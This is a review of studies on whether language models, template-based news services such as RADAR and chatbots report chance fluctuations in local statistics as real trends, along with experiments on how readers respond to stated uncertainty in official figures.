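The experiments on analysis agents mostly scored verdicts and p-values. A few research teams instead had models write prose from real records, then checked it for claims the records do not support. This task is closer to what a council or newsroom would ask of a language model, although the data cover students' sleep, prisoners' sentences and legal documents rather than local statistics such as burglaries or exam results.

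### Explaining a student's bad day

In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 14,922 explanations of American college students' unusual days. The data came from three earlier studies that tracked students' activity and sleep with phones and other sensors and asked about their mood. The researchers picked 829 cases in which one of these measures was at least one standard deviation below the student's own recent average. Three models then explained what may have contributed to each low value.

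One standard deviation is a low threshold. If a measure varies normally around a stable average, about 16% of days fall at least that far below it, or roughly one a week. With three independent measures, about 40% of days would qualify on at least one. The paper's appendix gives a z-score for the flagged measure in eight cases, and only one is beyond the conventional threshold of 1.96. Many of the 829 cases were therefore probably ordinary variation. A bad night's sleep always has some cause, but that cause need not be a change in the student's life.

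The researchers did not mention this possibility to the models. By describing each day as one on which a measure "deviates substantially" from the student's baseline, they implied that there was something to explain, much as the request for "the regularity" in random numbers did.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded every explanation on 16 yes-or-no questions in five groups. For the basic prompt, the last column gives the share of questions on which Claude found a fault, as a range across the three datasets.

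| Group | Questions | Example of a fault | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 3 | Naming a cause that the data do not support | 30–39% |
| Confidence | 3 | Presenting speculation as likely or established | 23–26% |
| Diagnostic inference | 3 | Inferring burnout or distress from sensor readings | 17–22% |
| Missing context | 3 | Treating missing data as a sign that nothing happened | 2–4% |
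| Timing | 4 | Explaining a day by something that happened later | Almost none |

The explanations averaged between two and three faults each. The models usually described the unusual day correctly but then added a cause, such as stress or social withdrawal, that the data could not establish.

None of the rubric's 16 questions concerns chance, so an explanation could treat an ordinary day as a significant event and still get a perfect score. The rubric also doesn't cover whether a figure is believable. In one case flagged for poor sleep, the record showed 25.67 hours of sleep, which is more than a day contains. GPT-5-nano called the value unusual and then offered possible explanations. The judge marked several faults in the explanations, but no question covered the failure to doubt the number.

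The rubric is also strict about unsupported explanations. The researchers asked models for contributing factors, and a hedged guess is a natural answer to that request. But they counted it as a fault if a model named a factor without support, even in a phrase such as "may suggest stress". Zhu and colleagues reply that hedging does not supply evidence, and that a guess about stress has no basis if nothing in the record concerns stress. Likewise, a report that burglaries "may have risen because of" dimmed street lights has no basis if nothing in the data concerns lighting.

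### More evidence and stricter instructions

The models explained each case with three different sets of evidence. The smallest set covered only activity, sleep and mood. The next added signals such as phone use and conversations, and the largest added context such as class deadlines or location. The table gives the average number of faults out of 16, as a range across the three datasets. The first two results columns are for the basic prompt.

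| Model | Least evidence | Most evidence | All cases, basic prompt | All cases, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.0–2.1 | 0.3–2.0 | 0.9–1.9 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.7–2.8 | 1.4–2.5 | 2.2–2.7 | 2.0–2.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3.1–3.4 | 3.2–3.6 | 3.2–3.4 | 1.3 |

Giving the models more evidence did not reliably reduce the faults. With more evidence, GPT-5-nano made slightly more faults in all three datasets. Llama made far fewer in two datasets but no fewer in the third, the only one that included students' own classes and deadlines. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such details give a model material for a plausible story without showing that the story is true. During term, most students have a deadline near any given day, whether the day is good or bad.

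Llama's lowest scores are hard to interpret because a model that only listed the readings would have no faults. The rubric gives no credit for a useful explanation, so it has no equivalent of a detection rate.

The extra evidence included more possible causes but not how often a day this bad occurs by chance. In much the same way, a council that added unemployment figures and the dates of policy changes to a table of burglaries would be supplying possible causes without showing how much burglaries vary by chance. Adding standard errors might have a very different effect, but this audit did not test that.

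The stricter prompt had six rules, which told the model, among other things, to propose no cause it could not trace to the data, to acknowledge missing data, and to separate observations from interpretations. It reduced faults by 37% to 42% overall, by about 60% for GPT-5-nano, and by only 6% to 18% for Qwen. The rules reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than overconfidence. The judge found five faults in one explanation written under the rules, in which Llama stated that the reason for a student's inactive day could not be determined conclusively but still offered interpretations.

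None of the six rules given to the model included the possibility that the day needed no explanation. Adding a sentence like the one that allowed "random" as an answer in the number-series experiment might have helped, but the researchers did not try this.

All three models were small. Llama had 3 billion parameters, Qwen had 7 billion, and GPT-5-nano was the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, so their fault rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The results also show no simple trend with capability. Llama, the smaller of the two open models, made the fewest faults under the basic prompt, while GPT-5-nano made the most but improved the most under the rules.

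### Sentencing reports for California lawyers

A model may do better if someone calculates the uncertainty for it. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) tested this on sentencing in California counties. The state's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge a conviction or sentence with statistical evidence of racial disparities. Komarla founded Redo.io, a non-profit whose online tool analyses about 95,000 prison records for such cases, so the paper evaluates its author's own product.

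Ordinary code first compares two ethnic groups in three ways. The odds ratio divides one group's odds of receiving a sentence by the other's, and the relative risk does the same with probabilities. A value of 1 on either measure means no difference. A chi-square test checks for an association between ethnicity and the sentence. GPT-5-mini then receives the results, including 95% confidence intervals, p-values and group sizes, and writes them up as a report for a lawyer.

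Komarla produced 30 reports with different counties, sentences and groups. People with at least upper-level undergraduate training in statistics scored them from 0 to 1, and so did GPT-5-mini.

| What the report should do | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the odds ratio's confidence interval | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Interpret the p-value | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Explain what the sample size means for the odds ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 |
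| Reconcile the three methods | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| State the limits of the data | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Attribute disparities to systemic factors, not to inherent criminality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall, including three further scores | 0.76 | 0.71 |

These scores reflect omissions as well as errors. One report correctly explained that an odds ratio was not significant because its interval included 1, but lost a quarter of the marks for leaving out the interval's endpoints, 0.663 and 2.308. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the reports misread the interval. The paper does not give the number of reports that presented a non-significant difference as a real disparity, a figure that would be more useful for local statistics.

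In a comparison of Mexican and White prisoners, the odds ratio for property crimes was 1.89, with an interval from 0.78 to 4.55. This could easily be misreported as a near doubling of the odds. A model acting as judge gave GPT-5-mini's report full marks for its treatment of both the interval and the p-value. This fits the idea that supplying intervals prevents many false claims, although Komarla did not test GPT-5-mini without them.

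The low score for sample size is less worrying than it looks, because a confidence interval already takes sample size into account. Komarla found that the model often gave the group sizes without explaining what they implied for reliability. The rubric also favours groups split no more unevenly than 60 to 40, but balance is a poor guide to precision. If the underlying rates are the same, groups of 5,000 and 500 estimate the difference between them with about a third of the standard error of two groups of 100. A report could therefore gain marks for warning against the larger comparison because it was unbalanced, even though that comparison is more precise.

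The perfect score for attribution has a different problem, which is that Komarla's rubric rewards explanations the data can't support. Komarla had instructed the model to attribute disparities to systemic factors. Sentencing records can't support claims about inherent criminality, so it is sensible to forbid them, but the records also can't establish that prosecutors' discretion or implicit bias caused a disparity. If the interval includes 1, there may be no disparity to explain. Zhu and colleagues' rubric would probably count an explanation based on systemic factors as an unsupported cause.

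The published sample report shows that a text can interpret every statistic correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. It compares how often White and Hispanic prisoners received a sentence type labelled "DSL". The odds ratio is 0.521, with an interval from 0.364 to 0.745, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Hispanic prisoners received this sentence more often, and GPT-5-mini concluded that the disparity "disfavors Hispanic individuals". But DSL almost certainly refers to California's Determinate Sentencing Law, under which courts set a fixed term. The other sentence types in the database are generally harsher, since they are mainly life sentences or sentences for repeat offenders ("second strikers" and "third strikers"). If so, the disparity may favor Hispanic prisoners. None of the rubric's criteria checks whether an outcome is good or bad for the people who receive it. A model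 could make the same mistake with an unfamiliar column in a council's spreadsheet.

The rubric also omits the number of comparisons. The tool lets lawyers quickly repeat an analysis with different definitions of a similar case, which Komarla presents as an advantage. This also makes p-hacking easy, because a lawyer could choose one result and the report would describe it accurately without mentioning the others.

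### Correct numbers in unsupported sentences

Reporters also use models to summarise documents, and the summaries can contain similar errors. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination, a statement the documents did not support.

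Few of these errors were invented names or numbers. More often, the tools added an unsupported description of a document's purpose or audience, or stated a senator's opinion as fact. ChatGPT once described the potential ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that was not in the document it cited. A fact-checker who verified only the names and figures would have missed most of the errors. A similar error with local statistics would be to report counts of 12 and 18 burglaries correctly but describe the difference as a crime wave.

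The 30% rate is rough because one researcher marked all the answers, which covered a single topic. Even if the answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 17% to 47%. Hagar and colleagues warn that their results show types of error rather than precise rates. They also conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt, because NotebookLM, which cites its sources, had 2 faulty answers out of 15, compared with 10 out of 25 for the other two tools. An exact test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.15, so chance could explain it.

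Automatic checks can confirm that a statement matches a table, but not that the change it describes is a real trend. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) uses code to check model-written statements against invented tables, covering claims such as "all" or "most", which code can verify exactly. "Burglary rose by 50%" would pass such a check if it matched the table, whether or not the town's underlying rate had changed. Matching numbers to a table also cannot detect causal claims that rest only on correlation or on one event following another, a different fault that *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026) classifies as an error of reasoning.

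### Calling a real change random

A model can also dismiss a change as random when it has a good explanation. *DataSage* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis agent, AgentPoirot, that found a sharp fall in sales in northern China in early February and attributed it to random variance. The fall coincided with the Spring Festival, a national holiday that disrupts trade every year.

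This is one example, not a measured rate, and it comes from ByteDance researchers who were promoting a competing system. But models could make the same mistake with local figures, because these have similar calendar effects. A seaside town may have more thefts every August, and even a comparison with the same month a year earlier can mislead if a holiday moves between months, as the Spring Festival does.

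The proposed remedy is to let the agent search the web for context. The agent would probably find the festival, but it could also find an event near almost any date, and in Zhu and colleagues' audit, models sometimes used extra context to tell unsupported stories. If the festival explains the fall, sales should also have fallen around the festival in earlier years, which the agent can check. It can't make the same check with only one year of burglary data from after the council dimmed the lights.

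InsightBench, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, would not penalise most false trends. It contains 100 business datasets, each with a list of known findings. Part of the score comes from matching each known finding with the most similar one that the agent reports. Extra false findings do not reduce that part, so an agent that reported every fluctuation could do well on it.

### How far to trust models as judges

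Zhu and colleagues had two co-authors grade a sample of 100 explanations. The two agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any fault, and 86% of the time on individual questions. Most answers to the individual questions were "no", so the graders would have agreed often by chance. If each had marked 12% of the questions at random, about the judge's average, they would have agreed 79% of the time. The paper reports no agreement rate between either grader and Claude.

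The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the fault rates, because a judge that is too strict will usually be too strict with the outputs from both prompts. The comparison is less reliable if cautious wording affects the judge's ratings, because the stricter prompt told the models to write cautiously.

Komarla compared the judge's scores directly with people's, and the averages were close, but the judge and the people may not have given low scores to the same reports. GPT-5-mini was also judging its own writing, although it gave lower scores than the people did on most criteria, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured itself. Komarla ran the judge 15 times on each report. When it scored how well a report reconciled the three methods, its scores for the same report typically varied by 0.11. Averaging 15 runs reduces that variation to about 0.03, but doesn't reduce the average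 gap of 0.09 between the judge's scores and people's.

For local statistics, a model is better suited to judging whether a sentence claims a trend or a cause than whether the evidence supports that claim. Code can often check the evidence with a calculation, and it doesn't share the tendencies of the model that wrote the report.

### No direct test on local official statistics

No published study appears to have tested the question directly by having a model write reports from official statistics for small places and counting the reported trends and differences that chance could explain. The closest studies test earlier steps in writing such reports.

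Some audits test whether a model can find the right figure. In a pilot described by FedScoop, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered 2.1% of questions about local health estimates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Giving models a direct connection to the data raised accuracy to 95% across that dataset and another on federal spending. Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez, of the Urban Institute, found that answers were much worse when a question required a specific figure, such as enrolment at one school, than when it required a definition. The IMF's *StatGPT* (2026) also warns that chatbots often give plausible but incorrect official statistics.

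*Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) tests models' own estimates for neighbourhoods in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The models' estimates for the parts of a neighbourhood often failed to add up to their estimate for the whole. The researchers checked whether random differences between runs could explain this, and none of their simulations produced a mismatch as large as the real one for averaged answers. This was the right kind of test for the models' estimates, but the researchers did not examine whether the models would check for random variation in data about the neighbourhoods.

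Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, tested how accurately models calculate statistics, using 35 tasks on individual records from the American Community Survey. Models that had the data and could run code got between 75% and 92% of the descriptive tasks right. The researchers compared the models' estimates with validated answers and did not score any prose about them.

A model could therefore pass all these tests by finding a county's poverty rate, calculating it correctly and adding up the neighbourhoods, and still write that poverty is rising when the change is well within the margin of error. Researchers could check that claim against the Census Bureau's significance results, without relying on a judge's opinion.

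## Automated local news and chatbots in use

News agencies were automating stories about local statistics before language models could write them. The largest such service in the UK is RADAR (Reporters And Data And Robots), which the Press Association, the national news agency, launched with the start-up Urbs Media. RADAR produces stories using rules written by people, so an editor can work out in advance when a rule would report noise as a change.

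### One template, 200 stories

Columbia Journalism Review's *Boosting local news with data journalism and automation* (2019) describes how five data reporters and two editors produced about 8,000 stories a month. A reporter took a government dataset with figures for each area, decided which angle was newsworthy and added some national background. The reporter then wrote a template of text fragments and if-then-else rules that fitted the text to each area's figures. Each reporter wrote about two templates a week, and each template yielded about 200 local versions.

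One version began by reporting that 18 people were killed and 162 seriously injured on Shropshire's roads in 2017. That sentence doesn't describe a trend. Comparing the deaths with the previous year's would need more care, because by the z formula 18 deaths does not differ significantly from any number from 9 to 31. The true range is probably wider, since one crash can kill several people.

Diakopoulos (2019), in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced journalism offers a glimpse of the future*, illustrates the rules with an earthquake report. The program prints "strong earthquake" if the magnitude is above 7 and otherwise checks the next condition. The simplest rule for burglary would print "rose" if this year's count is higher than last year's and "fell" if it is lower. Suppose the expected number of burglaries in each of 200 towns is 12 in both years. A town's two counts would be equal only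 about 8% of the time, so the program would print "rose" in about 92 stories and "fell" in another 92, with correct figures in all of them.

The reporter could set a threshold, but it would have to depend on the size of the counts. A magnitude 7 earthquake is the same size everywhere, whereas a 50% rise in burglaries gives a z of 1.1 when they go from 12 to 18 and 11 when they go from 1,200 to 1,800. The table compares three possible rules for towns that expect 12 burglaries in the first year. In the last column, the expected number itself rises to 18.

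| Condition for printing "rose" or "fell" | Unchanged towns that get either word | Towns with a real 50% rise that get "rose" |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 92% | 84% |
| A rise of at least half, or a fall of at least a third | 36% | 52% |
| A z of at least 1.96 in either direction | 5% | 20% |

The third rule removes most of the false trends but misses four out of five real rises. Most towns would therefore get the "else" text, which should not describe burglary as stable. It could read "The town recorded 18 burglaries, compared with 12 the year before, a difference that could be due to chance." A journalist would need to write that sentence only once for all 200 towns.

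RADAR had three checks in 2019, according to Diakopoulos. One journalist read a sample of the stories, another traced their claims back to the data, and an editor reviewed the template's logic. "Burglary rose from 12 to 18" would pass the first two checks because it is readable and accurate, even if the increase was due to chance. The editor could correct every version of the story at once by changing the template, but only if they thought to consider random variation. Diakopoulos does not describe any of the checks as a test for this.

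### What newsrooms did with the stories

Publishers often left RADAR's wording unchanged. JPI Media, a newspaper chain, published 95% of the stories with only minor changes and a local headline. RADAR's audit of its October 2018 output found that print publications reworked about half of the stories and online publications about one in five.

For *Automated Journalism in UK Local Newsrooms*, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Barling (2023) interviewed nine journalists and editors who regularly used RADAR and two RADAR employees. The interviews took place between September 2021 and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. One journalist called RADAR's process "a bit of a black box". Some checked the source data occasionally, but most trusted the data and the stories because they had no time to check them. Almost none told readers about the automation.

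Several habits the journalists described could make random variation more prominent. One editor said a story the newsroom had rejected as uninteresting might look "really good" the following week if there was little other news. Journalists also added interviews so that local people could explain the figures. If a figure changed by chance, an official who explains it will be giving a cause for random variation, although a good interviewee might point out that the numbers are small.

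Thäsler-Kordonouri and Barling report nothing about chance variation, so their study can't show how often such stories misled anyone. One editor mentioned having to interpret for readers "whether it's significant", but may have meant importance rather than statistical significance. Interviews are also an incomplete record of what journalists do. *What Comes After the Algorithm?* (2024) compared automated stories with the versions journalists had edited and found kinds of editing that nobody had mentioned in interviews.

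*Too many numbers and worse word choice* found that readers had more trouble understanding automated articles than manually written ones, even after journalists had edited the automated ones, and recommends using fewer numbers. City St George's, a university in London, says the automated articles came from RADAR. Cutting numbers could help or harm, depending on which ones are cut. If a sentence gives both a percentage change and the small counts behind it, the editor should cut the percentage.

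### RADAR since 2019

RADAR was still publishing every week in mid-November 2025. Its social media posts from that autumn list about eight or nine topics a week, including homicide, prison safety, school absence and hospital waiting times. RTS's *AI*, an account of a Royal Television Society discussion from around 2023, puts RADAR's output at about 150,000 stories a year.

According to that account, the service uses "machine learning", but more detailed descriptions refer to templates. An undated profile by Cision, a media directory, describes stories "written by skilled human journalists, then mass localised by robots". No public description seems to mention a language model, though RADAR could have started using one without announcing it.

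One of RADAR's posts shows how a sound national story can become unreliable when reported locally. Police recorded 473 upskirting offences (taking pictures under someone's clothing without consent) in the year to June 2025, up 20% from 395. The z for that rise is 2.6, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, though better recording could. Across the 43 police forces of England and Wales, however, the average count per force rose only from about 9 to 11.

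If all the forces were the same size and the risk had risen by 20% everywhere, about 13 of the 43 would still have recorded a fall. A template with the simplest rule would report that upskirting fell in those 13 areas, even though the risk there had risen. A better local version would give the area's count, report the rise as a national one, and note that the local figures are too small to show a change. RADAR's post gives only the national figures, so it doesn't show whether any local version made this mistake.

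### Services in which a model writes the story

Newer services generate the wording with a language model instead of a reporter's template. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Ancestry.com, launched one called Daily News in October 2026. It lets people run a publication about their own town and fill it with AI-generated articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*, published that December, counted 45 publications, of which 34 had a human editor and 11 were labeled as having no local editor yet. Editors can leave as many decisions to the AI as they like.

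The articles draw mainly on Citizen Portal, a site Allen founded in 2023 that collects government documents and transcripts of public municipal meetings. Its AI tools look for newsworthy items and summarise them. Allen's company plans to add other public information soon. Unlike RADAR, Daily News is therefore not yet known to write stories from tables of crime or school figures.

Meeting summaries can still include second-hand statistics. If a police chief tells the council that burglary is up 50%, an accurate summary will repeat the claim, and the transcript may not include the counts needed to check it. After publication, Daily News uses AI to score each article on newsworthiness, sources and political leaning. An article that faithfully reports a rise that is due to chance could score well on all three.

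Very small places would be especially difficult. Allen said that people were signing up from towns with a few hundred residents. At the burglary rate in the earlier example, a town of 500 would average 0.6 burglaries a year. It would have none in 55% of years and two or more in 12%, so a year with two burglaries after a year with none would be weak evidence that the underlying rate had risen.

Errors in model-written stories may also be harder to find. An editor can read one RADAR rule and know what it will produce for 200 places. A model may describe the same two counts as "a rise" in one town and "a surge" in another, so someone has to check the actual stories, or at least a sample.

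Other services also rely mainly on meetings and official announcements. South Shore News covers government meetings in 19 communities near Boston and had 350 paying subscribers in June (Kennedy, 2026, *How AI-generated local news coverage undermines those who are trying*). By November, four AI networks covered the single town of Lexington, Massachusetts (Kennedy, 2026, *How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime*). A new site, the Colorado Crier, asked at least one state body for permission to republish its press releases (Hutchins, 2026, *AI 'newsroom' coming to your town in Colorado?*). The site's policy allows AI to write and translate content.

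Press releases are a likely source of false trends, because a council may announce a good year without testing whether it was due to chance. Reporters at the British publisher Newsquest use AI to turn press releases into stories and then check the facts and quotes, according to Press Gazette. A story that copied the release's figures correctly would pass that check even if the rise it reported was due to chance.

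Tim Regan-Porter, who runs the Colorado Press Association, told Hutchins that a clearly labelled digest of public meetings could be useful in a community with very little coverage. He worried most that residents would think their news needs were being met, which would make it harder to pay for original reporting. A reporter who knows the town might know, for instance, that one burglar committed six of the 18 break-ins. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* still has people do this kind of work. Its tool Scrape finds local leads for editors to follow up, according to Lenfest Institute's *How The Philadelphia Inquirer built Scrape* (2026).

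### Adoption and error

AI-written news was already fairly common in 2025. University of Maryland researchers ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,000 online articles published by 1,500 newspaper brands between June and September of that year, and concluded that about 9% were partly or fully AI-generated (quoted in One Man and His Blog's *The siren song of AI scale*, 2025).

That figure measures adoption. It doesn't show how many of the articles concerned local statistics, or how many of those reported chance variation as a trend. Estimating an error rate would require a random sample of statistical stories and the counts behind them. It would also require a matching sample of stories written by people, because human reporters make the same mistake.

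People made all the documented misreadings described earlier, such as the *BMJ*'s verdict on a Norwich fertility clinic. None of the accounts of RADAR, Daily News or the other services describes an automated local story that presented noise as a trend. But none of these accounts was based on a search for such errors, so the lack of examples is only weak reassurance.

### Getting official figures from a chatbot

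People can also ask a chatbot about their town instead of reading a news story. In July 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes economic and social statistics, warned that figures can lose important context between a statistical office and a chatbot's user. Its examples are the reference period, a footnote about a revision, and notes on method. A confidence interval could be lost in the same way.

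The OECD's evidence comes from related tasks rather than a direct test on official statistics. In one study, researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. The OECD suggests that a withdrawn or superseded statistical series could likewise stay in circulation. This is plausible, but failing to mention a retraction differs from leaving out a margin of error, which often appears beside the estimate in the same table. In another study, information retrieval was 90.7% accurate on well-structured policy text and 85.6% accurate on less structured text. This suggests statistical offices could help by publishing estimates and their uncertainty in a form that lets software read both together.

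Chatbot answers are harder to monitor than news stories. Anyone can compare a published article with the data, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer, and another user may get a different one. Researchers can question a chatbot themselves, but they have to guess how residents would phrase the questions. The OECD wants statistical offices to monitor how others reformulate their figures after release. It also notes that nobody yet knows whether chatbots will raise or lower trust in official statistics.

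UK statistical offices seem to make little use of AI in producing their figures. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) describes current use as limited and mostly confined to research, testing and administrative support. One example is Survey Assist, an ONS tool that helps sort survey responses into categories. The regulator expects producers to apply its Code of Practice to AI as they would to any other statistical method, and is updating its guidance on models accordingly. But it acknowledges that there is "no single overall view" of how much AI the statistical system uses.

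The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) said in reply to a 2025 freedom of information request that it was not using generative AI in live statistical production but was exploring the possibility. All employees had access to Microsoft's Copilot, and ONS prohibited other chatbots. It did not say whether employees used Copilot to draft the commentary that accompanies its figures, where a false trend would be most likely to appear.

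## How readers respond when uncertainty is stated

A report can give the right margin of error and still mislead readers who ignore it. Since about 2017, researchers have tested how people react to stated uncertainty in experiments with thousands of participants. Most experiments used national figures such as unemployment, and they measured trust more often than whether readers mistook random variation for a real change.

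### The argument over false certainty

Manski (2015), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics*, criticised US statistical agencies for publishing economic figures as single numbers without a measure of error. Users may take such a figure as exact or wrongly guess the size of its error. In a column for VoxEU, he separates three sources of uncertainty. Agencies revise early figures as more data arrive, some data stay missing because people don't answer surveys, and it can be unclear what a figure measures. Burglary figures have the same problems, since some victims never report the crime. Even a correct standard error doesn't include these sources, so it understates the uncertainty.

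Manski suggested that the US Congressional Budget Office publish a low and a high estimate of each proposed law's cost. Some agencies already do more than that. With each jobs report, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a table showing which changes are significant at the 90% level, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data*. But the table is in the supplemental files, where a hurried reporter could easily miss it.

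Critics usually reply to Manski with testable claims: readers ignore hedges or find them confusing, and people who dislike a figure will use the uncertainty to dismiss it.

### Ranges and vague sentences

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments with 4,249 people that compared numerical ranges with verbal hedges. In the first, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence.

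The table pools all four experiments. Effects are in standard deviations of readers' ratings, compared with giving the estimate alone.

| Outcome | Range added | Sentence added |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers thought a fall in unemployment of "an estimated 116,000" was no less certain than a fall of 116,000, and adding "around" to a migration figure also had no detectable effect. The numerical format also mattered in the third experiment, which had 1,200 participants. Trust in the numbers fell by about half a point when they came with "±99,000" or as a range with no central estimate, but hardly at all when the range followed the estimate in brackets. A journalist interviewed for *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) recommended the same order for election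 polls, with the average first and the range in brackets.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people in 12 countries. They used an estimate that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. Adding the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26.

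Both teams recommend ranges because they reduce trust so little, which is an odd reason to recommend them for a noisy local figure. If the data can't show whether burglary has risen, readers should put less trust in a reported rise. If a range doesn't lower their trust, they may not have noticed it. In a second experiment, Kerr and colleagues told 2,309 people in the UK that there were currently about 555 COVID-19 deaths a day. Readers who also saw the range, 439 to 698, rated the number as no more uncertain than those who did not (3.70 and 3.72 out of seven). The vague sentence raised the rating to 4.54.

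A vague statement of uncertainty makes readers doubt precise and imprecise figures alike. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this with 877 people by varying the size of the uncertainty. The numerical ranges went from about 2% either side of the unemployment estimate to about 10%, and the sentences said the figure could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower. The size made little difference to how uncertain the number seemed. It explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings, though the p-value of 0.055 doesn't show that it had no effect. The researchers suspect that readers could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow without something to compare it with.

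### A rise in unemployment on the BBC website

The most realistic test ran on the live BBC News website on 15 October 2019. An article reported that UK unemployment "unexpectedly rose to 3.9%" from 3.8%. The site randomly showed readers that version, one that said "an estimated 3.9%", or one that added the range "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)", then invited them to take a short survey. The analysis covered 1,531 people. Those who saw the range rated the figure as slightly more uncertain (3.56 out of seven, compared with 3.31), but their trust in the number, the statisticians and the journalist did not differ detectably. The word "estimated" again had no clear effect.

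The range around the 3.9% figure included the previous figure of 3.8%. If it was a 95% interval and the earlier figure was equally uncertain, with independent errors, the rise was only 0.7 times its standard error. Yet all three versions said that unemployment "rose", and readers were asked how certain the 3.9% was, not whether unemployment had really gone up. A reader could have noticed the range, trusted everyone involved and still believed in a rise that the data did not establish.

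### What readers learn from a range

*Communicating Data Uncertainty* (Galvão and Mitchell, 2022) reports two other experiments, which did test whether readers understood how large the error in an official estimate could be. The experiments surveyed more than 3,000 UK adults in November 2018 and 4,201 in August 2020, with funding from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). Everyone saw the latest official estimate of annual GDP growth, which was 1.5% in the first survey and −21.7% in the second. Some groups saw only the estimate, while others also saw a verbal warning or a numerical display such as a 60% interval or a bell curve. ONS revises these estimates for years, and past revisions have a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points.

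People who saw only the estimate expected some error but judged its size poorly. On average they gave a 50% chance that growth was exactly the published figure, when the chance is about 5% if "exactly" means correct to one decimal place. Asked for the highest and lowest values that would not surprise them, they typically gave a range 1 point wide in 2018 and 10 points wide in 2020. A 95% interval based on past revisions would be about 3 points wide. These results support Manski's claim that people guess wrongly. In 2020, when the typical range was too wide, numerical displays of uncertainty reduced this exaggerated doubt.

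The displays taught people less about probability. In one question, people chose from seven answers for the chance that growth was within 0.3 points of the estimate. The correct answer was 30%. About 10% of those who saw only the estimate answered correctly, fewer than the 14% expected from random guessing. The 60% interval and the bell curve raised this share by 3 to 7 points, so most people still got it wrong, though the question was hard and the interval didn't directly give the answer. Adding "about" to the estimate tended to have little effect.

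Galvão and Mitchell found no loss of trust in ONS, but they measured trust indirectly, by asking readers why ONS revises its figures. Readers who saw the uncertainty were no more likely to blame mistakes or vested interests for the revisions.

Most numerical displays brought probability estimates closer to the correct ones among readers who had heard of ONS, trusted it and knew what GDP was. Among uninformed and distrustful readers, these displays had little or no effect, and verbal warnings made estimates worse. The objection that uncertainty confuses people is therefore partly right, but it applies more to verbal warnings than to numbers.

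### Readers who dislike the figure

The migration experiment by van der Bles and colleagues tested whether hostile readers use stated uncertainty as a reason to reject bad news. Its 1,050 participants were chosen to resemble the UK population. People opposed to immigration trusted the official figure less to begin with, but a range or a hedge did not change their trust any more than it changed other people's. Earlier research cited in the same paper, however, found that people's beliefs about climate change and gun laws affected how they read ambiguous ranges on those subjects.

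Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Their own larger experiments found no such effect on trust in the source. Critics fear something closer to a politician telling the public that the figures are too uncertain to matter, which none of these experiments included.

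A local council might use the same caveat selectively, calling a bad year random variation and then announcing a good year without mentioning chance.

### Charts that stop people overreading differences

A few studies address false trends more directly by asking people to compare figures or act on them. In 2014, the *New York Times* published an interactive chart that simulated US jobs reports. Employment grew by a steady 150,000 jobs a month, but the simulated reports could show job growth trending upward because each estimate can be wrong by about 105,000 either way, as the Tow Center's *Sampling and Quantified Error* explains. If two months' errors are independent, the difference between their growth figures is uncertain by about 148,000, so an apparent doubling from 100,000 to 200,000 could easily be noise.

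In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) adapted this chart for two experiments. Participants saw a series of jobs figures and judged which of two underlying trends had produced it. They also saw how much the figures would vary under each trend, shown as error bars, a set of overlaid lines, or an animation of one simulated outcome after another. People who saw the animation could identify the correct trend from weaker evidence than the others could. The task was easier than reading the news in one respect, since participants knew the two candidate trends in advance.

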